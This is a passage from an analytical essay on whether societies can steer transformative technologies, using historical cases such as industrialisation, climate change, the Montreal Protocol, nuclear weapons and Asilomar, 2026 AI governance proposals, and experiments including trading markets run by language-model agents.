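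The wage data cannot settle the matter. In *Predictive Modeling the Past*, Paker, Stephenson and Wallis (2025) examined what they believe is the largest collection of English wage records and found an average of only thirteen observations of labourers' pay for each year. Their wage estimates differ from the standard series by more than 10 per cent in some decades. Most series are also based on daily pay, but nobody knows how many days people worked. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf use the pay of workers hired by the year and conclude that the usual method underestimates incomes during the Industrial Revolution. But if annual incomes rose partly because people worked more days, the extra money was not a pure gain.

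Feinstein tried to include some of what wages leave out, such as unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes his conclusion that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Although that average is uncertain, the hand trades were certainly ruined. Average wages began to rise steadily only around 1840, when a weaver who was 20 in 1800 would have been 60.

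### Deadly towns and later gains

Industrial towns were also dangerous places to live. In the 1840s the statistician William Farr calculated that life expectancy at birth was 45 years in rural Surrey but only 26 in Liverpool. Families crowded into cellars and back courts, and sewage got into the drinking water. *Inequality embodied*, a review of research on bones and social status, notes that skeletons from the industrial period show more stress in childhood and more early deaths.

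Towns became healthier partly through deliberate action. Parliament passed public health acts in 1848 and 1875, and cities borrowed large sums to build sewers and bring in clean water. They could have acted sooner, because once the link between filth and disease was widely accepted, the main obstacle was often that the ratepayers who elected town councils did not want to pay, while the people most likely to die had no vote. The harm therefore fails the third test, since councils and Parliament could have reduced it. It also fails the fourth, since it did not last, and by 1950 life expectancy in Britain was nearly 70.

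People who lived through industrialisation were poor judges of which harms would last. According to Allen, the economists Thomas Malthus, David Ricardo and Karl Marx all expected real wages to stay flat, though for different reasons. This roughly matched what they saw, but wages began a long rise within Marx's lifetime. That should make people cautious about calling any loss permanent while it is still going on.

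A society can recover from one such period and later enter another. Allen finds a similar pattern in the United States since 1973, where output per worker has grown but the average income of employees has hardly risen. He argues that in both periods one economic system was replacing another, first when factories replaced cottage industry and later when services replaced factories.

### Climate change as a delayed effect

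Global warming may be the most serious effect of industrialisation, and it took more than a century to become clear. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 5 or 6 °C. He had found the mechanism but misjudged its speed, expecting the doubling to take thousands of years at the rate people were then burning coal. He also misjudged its importance, later writing that a warmer climate would be welcome, particularly in cold countries.

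The evidence then built up slowly. In 1938 the British engineer Guy Callendar argued that warming had already begun, but few meteorologists believed him. Charles David Keeling began to measure carbon dioxide continuously in Hawaii in 1958 and soon showed that it was increasing. Scientific advisers warned the American president about the problem in 1965, but most of the public heard about it only around 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that warming was under way. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels were about 60 per cent higher in 2023 than in 1990.

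People at first failed to prevent climate change mainly because they did not foresee it, and later mainly because they did not coordinate. This fits Collingridge's control dilemma well, because by 1988 power stations, cars, steelworks and fertiliser plants all depended on fossil fuels. The companies that sold those fuels also had the money and the motive to encourage doubt about climate change.

Even a well-informed and honest government has a reason to delay. Like each of the ten players deciding whether to adopt a harmful technology, a country gets the whole benefit of the fuel it burns but bears only a small share of the damage. Much of the damage also falls on people not yet born. The Montreal Protocol on ozone was easier to agree because only a few companies made most of the chemicals and substitutes were within reach.

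Knowledge has still helped. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that people are not handling climate change well enough, but are much better off having seen it coming than if they had woken up one day in a different climate. Governments subsidised solar power until it became cheap, and cities can plan for higher sea levels.

Climate change comes closest of the modern cases to meeting the four tests. No one chose the warming as a goal, and although people have come to regret it, much of the carbon dioxide will affect the climate for many centuries. The doubtful test is whether a feasible actor could have prevented it. China, the United States and the European Union produce about half of all fossil-fuel emissions, so together they could have done a great deal. It is much less certain that they could realistically have agreed to act in 1990, when China was poor and the Soviet Union still existed.

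### Garfinkel's objection

Suppose that farming and industrialisation were as important as people say. It does not follow that anyone living through them could have made them go better. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to people who wanted to improve the distant future, made this point against the idea that AI must be a good thing to work on because it will change the world. His argument runs roughly as follows:

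1. To improve the long-run future, people need leverage. Something must be able to go more than one way, they must be able to tell in advance which way is better, and the result must last.
2. A technology can be enormously important without giving anyone leverage.
3. Farming and industrialisation were enormously important, but it is not clear what people early in either could have done to improve the world of today.
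4. Few decisions of any kind have had effects that lasted for many centuries, and people could seldom have predicted whether those effects would be good.
5. So the importance of AI does not show that people today have leverage over it.

For the third step, Garfinkel asks what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make "this industry thing" go well. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, he moved the date to 1750 and tried to answer the question. The Englishman might have helped inventions spread faster or tried to influence which country industrialised first. But Britain's dominance had largely faded two hundred years later, and one person or even a large organisation might have made little difference. Someone in 10,000 BC would have been in an even worse position. Being very early can also make a technology harder to influence. For example, an ancient Greek fascinated by electric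 eels could not have done much about twentieth-century power grids.

On the fourth step, Garfinkel accepts that some choices last. The US constitution still separates the branches of government, as its drafters intended, and the major religions have preserved early choices for thousands of years. He regards religions as the main exception to the rule that such choices fade. Ancient Egypt, by contrast, was a great power for thousands of years, but its culture has little influence now. He also points out that people who could fix some part of the world permanently would struggle to know what to fix, since it might suit later conditions badly.

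Garfinkel thought that work on AI safety and governance was more promising than most alternatives, partly because so few people were doing it. But he complained that people were more enthusiastic about it than the published arguments justified.

His objection both supports and weakens the fear that nobody will control a transformative technology. If nobody in 1780 had leverage, people failed to gain control of the largest technological change of the modern era. But if lasting lock-in is rare, their successors usually got further chances to gain it.

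### Replies to the objection

One reply to Garfinkel's example is that people in 1780 did have leverage, but over institutions more than machines. In 1787, a small group in London founded a society to abolish the slave trade. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807 and most slavery in the empire in 1833. The campaigners could see which outcome was better, and so far the main result has lasted. Their success does not show that anyone could have steered industrialisation. British mills went on buying cotton grown by enslaved people in America, so industrial growth worked against the campaigners' aims even as they won. But people who cannot direct a technology may still decide some of the terms on which others use it.

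People today also know more than the Englishman did. He had no word for the industrial revolution and no earlier one to study. People now have economic statistics, historical examples and researchers whose job is to look ahead, which improves their chance of recognising a problem. However, recognising a problem does not ensure that people will solve it. Governments have known about global warming for decades, and emissions have still grown.

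Another reply is that Garfinkel looks for decisions that lasted, and finds few, whereas the fear is about results that nobody decided on. Such results have often lasted. Farming has lasted ten thousand years. Slavery, which Garfinkel says became much more common after farming began, remained legal in much of the world until the nineteenth century. Hunters probably helped to wipe out mammoths and other large animals without meaning to, and those species are still extinct. Designed institutions may decay because later generations have to keep choosing to maintain them, but population, geography or extinction can make an unplanned result last. This reply considerably weakens the fourth step as a reason for comfort, although it does not show that lasting results are usually bad.

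The future might also differ from the past. Garfinkel suggested to Lempel and colleagues that people may eventually build their values and institutions into software and step back from running them. Such arrangements could be far harder to change than a constitution, which every generation reinterprets. He was unsure what this implied for decisions people make now, and in 2018 he thought irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely to come soon. Companies rewrite their software constantly, so these arrangements would become permanent only if the people who wanted to change them had lost the authority or the skill to do so.

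Influence can be worth having even if its effects are temporary. A town council that built sewers in 1840 instead of 1870 would have saved thousands of lives, whatever difference it made to the year 2000. Garfinkel was addressing people who cared mainly about the very long run, but avoiding fifty bad years takes much less foresight than improving the next ten thousand.

### The limits of historical cases

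Farming and industrialisation are famous because they changed so much and hurt so many people. Historians have less reason to write about technologies that spread quietly and did little harm, or about dangers that people dealt with early. Well-known cases therefore cannot show how often new technologies escape control, and two cases would be too few even if chosen at random.

No one can rerun history either. A person who watches one of Pólya's urns settle at 70 per cent red learns nothing from it about how often other urns settle at 20 per cent. Farming provides better evidence than industrialisation because people invented it independently in several regions and became shorter in many of them, so the loss of height was probably not a local accident. Industrialisation offers no such comparison, because other countries copied British machines and learned from British mistakes. Nobody can say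 whether a first industrial revolution in China or France would have had a similar pause.

Hindsight also distorts the record. It can make a harm look avoidable, because knowing the result makes it easy to pick out the correct forecast from the mistaken ones. Arrhenius looks like a prophet now because warming turned out to matter, but people who listened to him would have expected the problem to be thousands of years away and probably pleasant. Malthus and Ricardo were just as eminent in their day, and they were wrong about wages. Hindsight can also make a harm look inevitable, because the alternatives that people argued for at the time have been forgotten.

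Judgements about the effects of farming and industrialisation can depend on the period considered. On Allen's figures, British real wages were 12 per cent higher in 1840 than in 1780, and by 1900 they were about two and a half times as high. A historian who judged farming by its effects in 5000 BC would judge it much more harshly than one who included modern medicine. Climate change could reverse the judgement of industrialisation again. AI has been in wide use for far less time than the weavers waited for wages to recover.

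## Technologies that people restrained or redirected

People have sometimes given up a profitable technology, limited its spread or replaced it with something safer. These cases are evidence against the claim that nobody can steer technology, and the four tests help to judge how strong each one is.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Early refrigerators used gases that could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928 the American engineer Thomas Midgley helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as replacements that did not burn and were barely toxic. For more than forty years nobody suspected that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine, which destroys ozone.

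The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses of CFCs kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole in the ozone layer was opening over Antarctica every spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what caused the hole. At first the treaty required rich countries only to halve their CFC production and use by 1999. As the evidence improved, governments agreed in 1990 to end both, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996.

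Production and consumption of the controlled chemicals have fallen by over 99 per cent, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly. WMO expects it to return to 1980 levels in about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The size of the ozone hole also varies from year to year. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and peaked at 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributed its size to the weather and said that the long-term recovery was still on track.

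The substitutes that made the treaty easier to accept were partly a result of regulation. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for alternatives in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986. Substitutes also make restrictions easier to enforce. In the game with ten players, each player gained 3 by adopting a harmful technology, so a fine of 4 deterred them only if inspectors caught more than three adopters in four. If a harmless substitute provides 2.5 of that 3, the harmful technology offers only 0.5 more, and inspectors need to catch just over one adopter in eight.

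The treaty also addressed each country's incentive to stay outside it. Members stopped buying the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined, and later stopped selling the chemicals to them. Poor countries got an extra ten years to comply and a fund to help pay for the change. Scientists also detected cheating. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

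The substitutes also had side effects. Manufacturers first moved to related chemicals that did less damage to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, governments agreed to cut HFCs too. WMO says 164 parties have ratified it. International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. It adds that factories still use some controlled chemicals as raw materials and are leaking more of them than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that these leaks and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

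Nobody foresaw or chose the damage to the ozone layer, but people were able to form a coalition that stopped it. Governments lacked good foresight, so they began with a modest treaty and corrected it repeatedly, including when their own remedy caused a problem, much as Collingridge recommended.

### Nuclear weapons

As a presidential candidate in 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that ten to twenty countries could have a nuclear capability by the end of 1964. In March 1963 he said that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The number of nuclear-armed countries has grown from four at that time to nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed having the weapons. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

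Deliberate policy is part of the reason few countries have nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and accepted inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The United States also gave many of its allies less reason to want bombs by protecting them, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop working towards their own.

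The gap between Kennedy's numbers and the outcome still exaggerates what policy achieved. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his warning may have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Forecasters also tended to assume that countries able to build a bomb would want one. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argued in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that very few national leaders have wanted one. That would explain Switzerland better than South Korea, whose government wanted a bomb but gave up under pressure.

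Governments have had much less success in eliminating nuclear weapons than in limiting who has them. In June 1945, before anyone had tested a bomb, scientists in Chicago predicted an arms race. The United States proposed international control in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected its terms. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, which is still enough to destroy many countries. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. People have regretted nuclear weapons for eighty years without getting rid of them. But governments foresaw the danger and chose to build the weapons anyway, so this is not a case of an outcome that no one steered.

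### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but colleagues persuaded him to wait. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments of this kind.

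About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would have to wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into rules for the scientists it paid.

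The voluntary pause lasted only about seven months. The funder began to relax the strict rules within three years, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments because the work had produced no sign of the feared harm. Local safety committees and graded levels of laboratory security are still in use.

Scientists at Asilomar agreed on rules for genetic engineering research while the technology was still easy to change and before they knew its effects. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that people will rarely have good reason to act so early. The scientists could also relax the rules once they knew more. It is less clear that the rules prevented any harm. If the engineered organisms were harmless, there would have been no outbreak even without the rules, so the scientists did not control that outcome.

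Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that at pivotal moments much depends on the character and ideas of a few individuals. Asilomar is a good example, but the scientists there influenced only people who shared their norms or depended on the same funders. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting around the time their government was secretly setting up a large programme to develop such weapons, partly through genetic engineering.

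### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

The best-known account of a country abandoning a weapon is *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by the American essayist Noel Perrin. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers. Perrin thought Japan had more guns than any European country by the end of the century. In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered farmers to hand in their weapons, and from 1607 the Tokugawa government restricted gun-making to licensed smiths and gradually ordered fewer guns.

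Perrin gave several reasons for the change. Japan had a large warrior class, whose members attached great symbolic value to swords and disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. And because the country was hard to invade, its rulers could safely act on these preferences.

Historians of Japan have found this account too simple. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), showed that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them against wild boar and deer. In some places villagers had more guns than the local warriors. The government registered and licensed these guns rather than trying to eliminate them. Japan also had no major war for more than two centuries after 1638, so demand for military guns would have fallen regardless of what people thought of them.

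Perrin's case holds only in that the government controlled who could have guns and what they could use them for. Villagers who rose against their lords seldom took guns with them. This control ended after Commodore Perry's arrival in 1853. Regional lords bought modern Western rifles, and in 1868 an alliance of them overthrew the Tokugawa government.

A government did limit a useful weapon for a very long time, but the circumstances were unusual because it had defeated its rivals at home and had none nearby. It also limited guns partly to protect its own rule and did not consult farmers, so the case is better evidence that rulers can control a technology than that a society can.

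### Nuclear power and its opponents

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about a thousand American reactors by 2000, but there were 104. Protest movements grew in the United States and western Europe during the 1970s, and accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 strengthened them. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 per cent to 49.5 against opening a reactor their country had already built. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023.

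Opposition was only one cause of the slowdown. American power companies were cancelling reactor orders before Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected while interest rates and construction costs were rising. Protesters contributed to those costs by winning stricter rules and delaying projects in court, which makes the causes hard to separate. France decided in 1974 to build reactors quickly and came to get about 70 per cent of its electricity from them, which shows that a determined government could still choose a different course.

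Austrian voters controlled whether the reactor opened, but they did not vote on what would supply the electricity instead. Austria built a power station nearby that burned coal and gas. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that closing reactors cost Germany between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because people died from the pollution of the fossil fuels that replaced nuclear power.

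Most opponents of nuclear power did not want more coal, and some campaigned against both. Yet nuclear power stalled worldwide while coal continued to grow, a result hardly anyone had aimed for. People stopped a technology without controlling what happened afterwards, whereas the ozone negotiators kept meeting and dealt with the substitute chemicals too.

### What made restraint possible

Five conditions help explain why restraint was easier in some of these cases than in others. The table leaves out nuclear power because countries made separate decisions about it and never tried to agree on a common limit.

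| Condition | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Spread of nuclear weapons | Recombinant DNA | Firearms in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes, after licensing |
| Visible violations | Mostly: instruments detect the gases | Mostly: tests and large plants are hard to hide | Only in open research | Mostly |
| Available substitutes | Yes | Partly: protection by an ally | Partly: weakened bacteria | Yes: swords |
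| Agreed harms | Yes, after 1985 | Yes | No | Among the rulers |
| Weak rivalry | Yes | For some countries | Between laboratories, partly | Yes, until 1853 |

None of the conditions was necessary. Scientists at Asilomar disagreed sharply about how dangerous their work was, but they lost little by waiting. The superpowers were bitter rivals, but both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Four cases are too few to show which conditions matter most, since five conditions that can each be present or absent allow 32 combinations. People also remember these cases because restraint had some success. A fair test would include failures, such as climate change, where most governments agree about the harm but fossil fuels have many producers and users.

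### How many of the conditions hold for AI

AI comes closest to meeting the first condition. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and they depend on a small number of chip makers. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that two countries and a limited number of companies hold most of the capacity to turn AI into a weapon. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. It then matters little that there are few producers, because there are many users and no one can recall the copies.

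Violations are hard to see. A large data centre uses a great deal of electricity, but an outside observer cannot easily tell whether its computers are training a forbidden model or serving customers. In September 2026, Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not work if they were isolated, unevenly applied and impossible to verify, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

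For some uses, a narrow system can substitute for general AI. A hospital that wants to read X-rays, for example, can buy a system that does only that. CFCs were different because the damage they did to ozone had no value to anyone, so a substitute only had to absorb heat in a refrigerator without causing that damage. Many AI customers want the same ability that many critics fear, which is to do almost any task without supervision.

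People don't agree about the harms either. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that several leading figures in the industry, including some linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, want development to slow down, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed. The last condition fails most clearly, because rivalry is strong between companies and between the United States and China.

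On this count, AI partly meets the first condition, meets the second and third only in places, and does not meet the other two. This is a worse start than in any of the four cases, but conditions can change. In 1980 the ozone negotiators had not agreed on the harm CFCs caused and had few good substitutes, but seven years later they had a treaty. A dramatic accident might change AI policy as the ozone hole changed CFC policy. Gradual disempowerment would be less likely to, because there is no accepted way to measure how much influence people have lost.

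### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Macron later counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

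The developers who signed promised to disclose the capabilities and known risks of their models. They also promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, even during training, and to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies agreed to work on common evaluation methods and on sharing warnings about serious incidents.

The day after the meeting, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration. It contains no common limit on risk, no penalties and no inspectors. It concentrates on misuse and on AI systems that escape human control. A company could keep every promise in it while replacing all its workers, so the declaration would do little about a gradual loss of human influence.

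Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to start negotiating a global framework for managing the risks of AI. He wanted it developed within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because people held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Nuclear energy is an awkward example, because many voters rejected it despite strict regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to finish the negotiations.

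Macron made the suggestion most like the Montreal Protocol. He told the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before selling in a country's market. allAfrica reports that the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wanted to make it a condition of sale that buyers could cut off a model in an emergency. Trade rules of this kind could make it expensive to stay outside an agreement, as they did for CFCs. They would work only if the countries imposing them bought enough AI that developers would rather comply than lose the sales, and if those countries were willing to go without the models of any developer that refused.

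## Experiments and simulations on unpredictable group outcomes

Experimenters, unlike historians, can start many groups from the same point and see whether they end up in the same place. They can also change one condition, such as what people know about a danger, and keep everything else the same. But they have to work with small groups, low stakes and short time spans.

### The music market

Hit songs sell many times more copies than average ones, which suggests that they are much better, yet experts are bad at predicting which songs will be hits. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) investigated this with a website where 14,341 people, mostly Americans under 25, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

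About a fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers assigned the rest at random to eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so the worlds began as eight copies of the same market. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, visitors who could see the counts saw the most downloaded songs first.

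The researchers measured how unpredictable a song's success was by averaging the difference in its share of all downloads between every pair of worlds. A song with 1, 3 and 5 per cent in three worlds, for example, has differences of 2, 2 and 4 points, an average of about 2.7. Chance alone would produce some difference, so they made the same comparison between random halves of the people who had not seen any counts.

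In a 2006 experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, people downloaded songs in eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often others in their world had downloaded each song. A comparison group saw no download counts and was split at random into halves. Songs' shares of downloads differed more between worlds than between these halves, and the gap was larger when the list put popular songs first. The worlds had the same songs and similar people, so knowing more about either would not have told anyone which songs would become the most popular.

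Quality still mattered, as judged by how popular a song was with people who chose independently. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

In both runs of the market, downloads in all eight worlds were more unequal than among people who chose independently. An observer could have forecast that seeing other people's choices would produce bigger hits, but not which songs they would be, much as in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

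Participants had little at stake, and the typical visitor listened to one song and downloaded none. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it. But a company buying a power station has more reason to check its quality than a teenager choosing a free song. The experiment is good evidence that chance can decide between options of similar quality, but weaker evidence that a society will end up with a terrible one by chance.

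### Danger points that nobody can locate

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether people who can cooperate to avoid a danger when they know its threshold still do so when they don't. They put 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Each chip bought paid every member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, neither of which was binding.

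Each student started with €31 and could spend €11 of it on chips. Each went home with €32.50 if everyone bought 15 chips, and with €16 if nobody bought any.

Eight of the ten groups that knew the danger point bought enough chips to reach it. In each of the two that failed, one member bought far fewer chips than he or she had pledged. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference, and all ten groups succeeded when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the danger point could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups bought only 77 on average. Nine of the ten were certain to suffer the loss, and the other had a 93 per cent chance of it. The students in these groups proposed higher targets than those who knew the danger point, but 82 per cent bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

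Incentives explain this. Suppose the danger point is known to be 150 and the group is about to buy exactly 150 chips. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses €15.05. Now suppose the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group is about to buy 200 chips, which would make everyone safe. Holding back one chip still saves €1, but it raises the chance of losing €15 by only one percentage point, an expected loss of 15 cents. After subtracting the lost 5-cent payment as well, the student is 80 cents better off. Everyone has the same reason to hold back, as in the game with ten players and a harmful technology.

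The students could cooperate well enough to avoid a danger when they knew where it was, but not knowing caused most groups to stop cooperating. Unlike the fishing crews, these students could have benefited from a better forecast.

How much better would the forecast have to be? If the possible danger points cover a range of *w* chips, one more chip lowers each student's expected loss by 15/*w* euros and pays 5 cents. Buying an expensive chip is therefore worthwhile only if

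15/*w* + 0.05 ≥ 1,

which means that *w* can be at most about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges.

| Possible danger points | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
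| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145–155 condition each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping, while no group in the 140–160 condition had any chance. Research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would therefore have removed four-fifths of the uncertainty, but no group would have escaped as a result. The results for 150 and for 100–200 closely match those of the 2012 study. The two papers probably share these groups, which would mean they are not fully independent evidence.

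The exact dividing line depends on the price of a chip and would differ in other settings. The reason for the failure should apply more widely, to any case where one party must give up something significant to hold back and doing so changes the overall risk only slightly. The students had an easier task than governments in one respect, because they knew that every danger point in the range was equally likely. In similar games, groups seem to do even worse when they do not know the odds, although early signs that others will share the burden help.

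Governments have an easier task in other respects. The students had one chance to act, and could not make binding agreements or punish anyone. Governments can change the incentives, as they did when they restricted trade with countries outside the Montreal Protocol. The experiments are a bad sign for any agreement that tries to stop AI from eroding human influence without such measures, because nobody knows how much influence people could lose and still recover it.

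These groups' failure was also easy to predict, and Barrett and Dannenberg predicted it from the incentives alone. A group can therefore lack control of an outcome that any informed observer could have forecast.

### Learning in complicated games

Real competitors often have many options and learn by trial and error which ones work. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011; journal version 2013), Galla and Farmer simulated two such players. Each had 50 possible moves, and the payoffs for every combination of moves were set at random at the start and did not change.

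The players keep a score for each move. Every round, a player reduces the old scores by a fraction *α* and adds what each move would have earned on average against the opponent's current habits. The player then uses each move with a probability proportional to e^(*β* × score), so moves with higher scores become more common. A large *α* means a short memory. An experience loses half its weight in about seven rounds if *α* is 0.1, and in about seventy if it is 0.01. A large *β* means a player reacts strongly to small differences in score. Economists have found that rules of this kind roughly describe how people learn in simpler games.

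Play tended to settle, with each player keeping the same mixture of moves, when one player's gain was nearly always the other's loss and both had short memories. When the two players' payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long, play usually never settled. It sometimes cycled, but it was often chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grew until they changed everything that followed. A move could almost disappear for a long time and then suddenly become common. The players' combined earnings had quiet periods and bursts of large swings, much like prices in financial markets.

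Once the payoffs are fixed, nothing in this simulation happens by chance, so someone who knew the scores perfectly could calculate the next round exactly. But an observer who knew only the past moves would need to find earlier situations similar to the present one, and in the most complicated cases no realistic amount of data would contain enough of them. Galla and Farmer could still use how opposed the players' interests were and how the players learned to predict fairly well whether a game would be chaotic.

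*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extended the simulation and found that complex behaviour became more likely as the number of players grew. In competitive games, play cycled or became chaotic. When players' interests were more aligned, play settled at one of many possible points. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026) describes a related game in which players who learn generally fail to find the best combination of strategies.

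These results support the claim that competition can be unpredictable even when its rules never change. They provide little evidence about lasting harm, because in chaotic games nobody is locked into one position for long. The games that settle at one of many points are more relevant to that concern, since players might all get stuck at a bad one. But the simulated players cannot talk, sign an agreement or change the payoffs, which are the main ways that real societies get out of such positions.

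### Groups of AI agents

Experimenters can rerun a group of AI agents hundreds of times, which would be slow and expensive with people. The agents in recent experiments are language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Companies are starting to use such agents for real work, so the experiments are evidence about AI as well as a rough analogy for human groups.

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) put six AI traders in a market that earlier researchers had designed for people. In each of 50 periods, every trader predicts an asset's price and earns more for a more accurate prediction. The price is the sum of the average prediction and a dividend of 3, divided by 1.05. If everyone predicts 60, the asset's true value, the price is 60. If everyone predicts 120, the price is about 117, so a prediction far above the asset's value can be nearly accurate when everyone makes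 it. In the earlier research, five of six human groups produced a bubble in which the price rose to more than five times the asset's value.

When all six traders were copies of one model, the result was usually easy to predict. Of the fifteen models, four always produced bubbles, ten never did, and one did in only some runs. The researchers then ran a market with six different models, two that had always produced bubbles on their own and four that never had. Bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 runs, some after a long calm period.

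In a further test, the calmer models adapted when each was placed with five copies of a model that produced bubbles. Their earnings were a poor guide to their effect on the market. Google's Gemini-3-Flash stopped predicting 60, worked out what the others were likely to predict, and earned more than they did, but it made the price swings worse. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini also began to follow the trend, but it earned less and made the swings smaller.

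An earlier experiment, *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), found instead that AI traders generally kept prices near the asset's true value, even when different models traded together. The instability that Saxena and colleagues found, with other models and in a different kind of market, is therefore not a general property of mixed groups.

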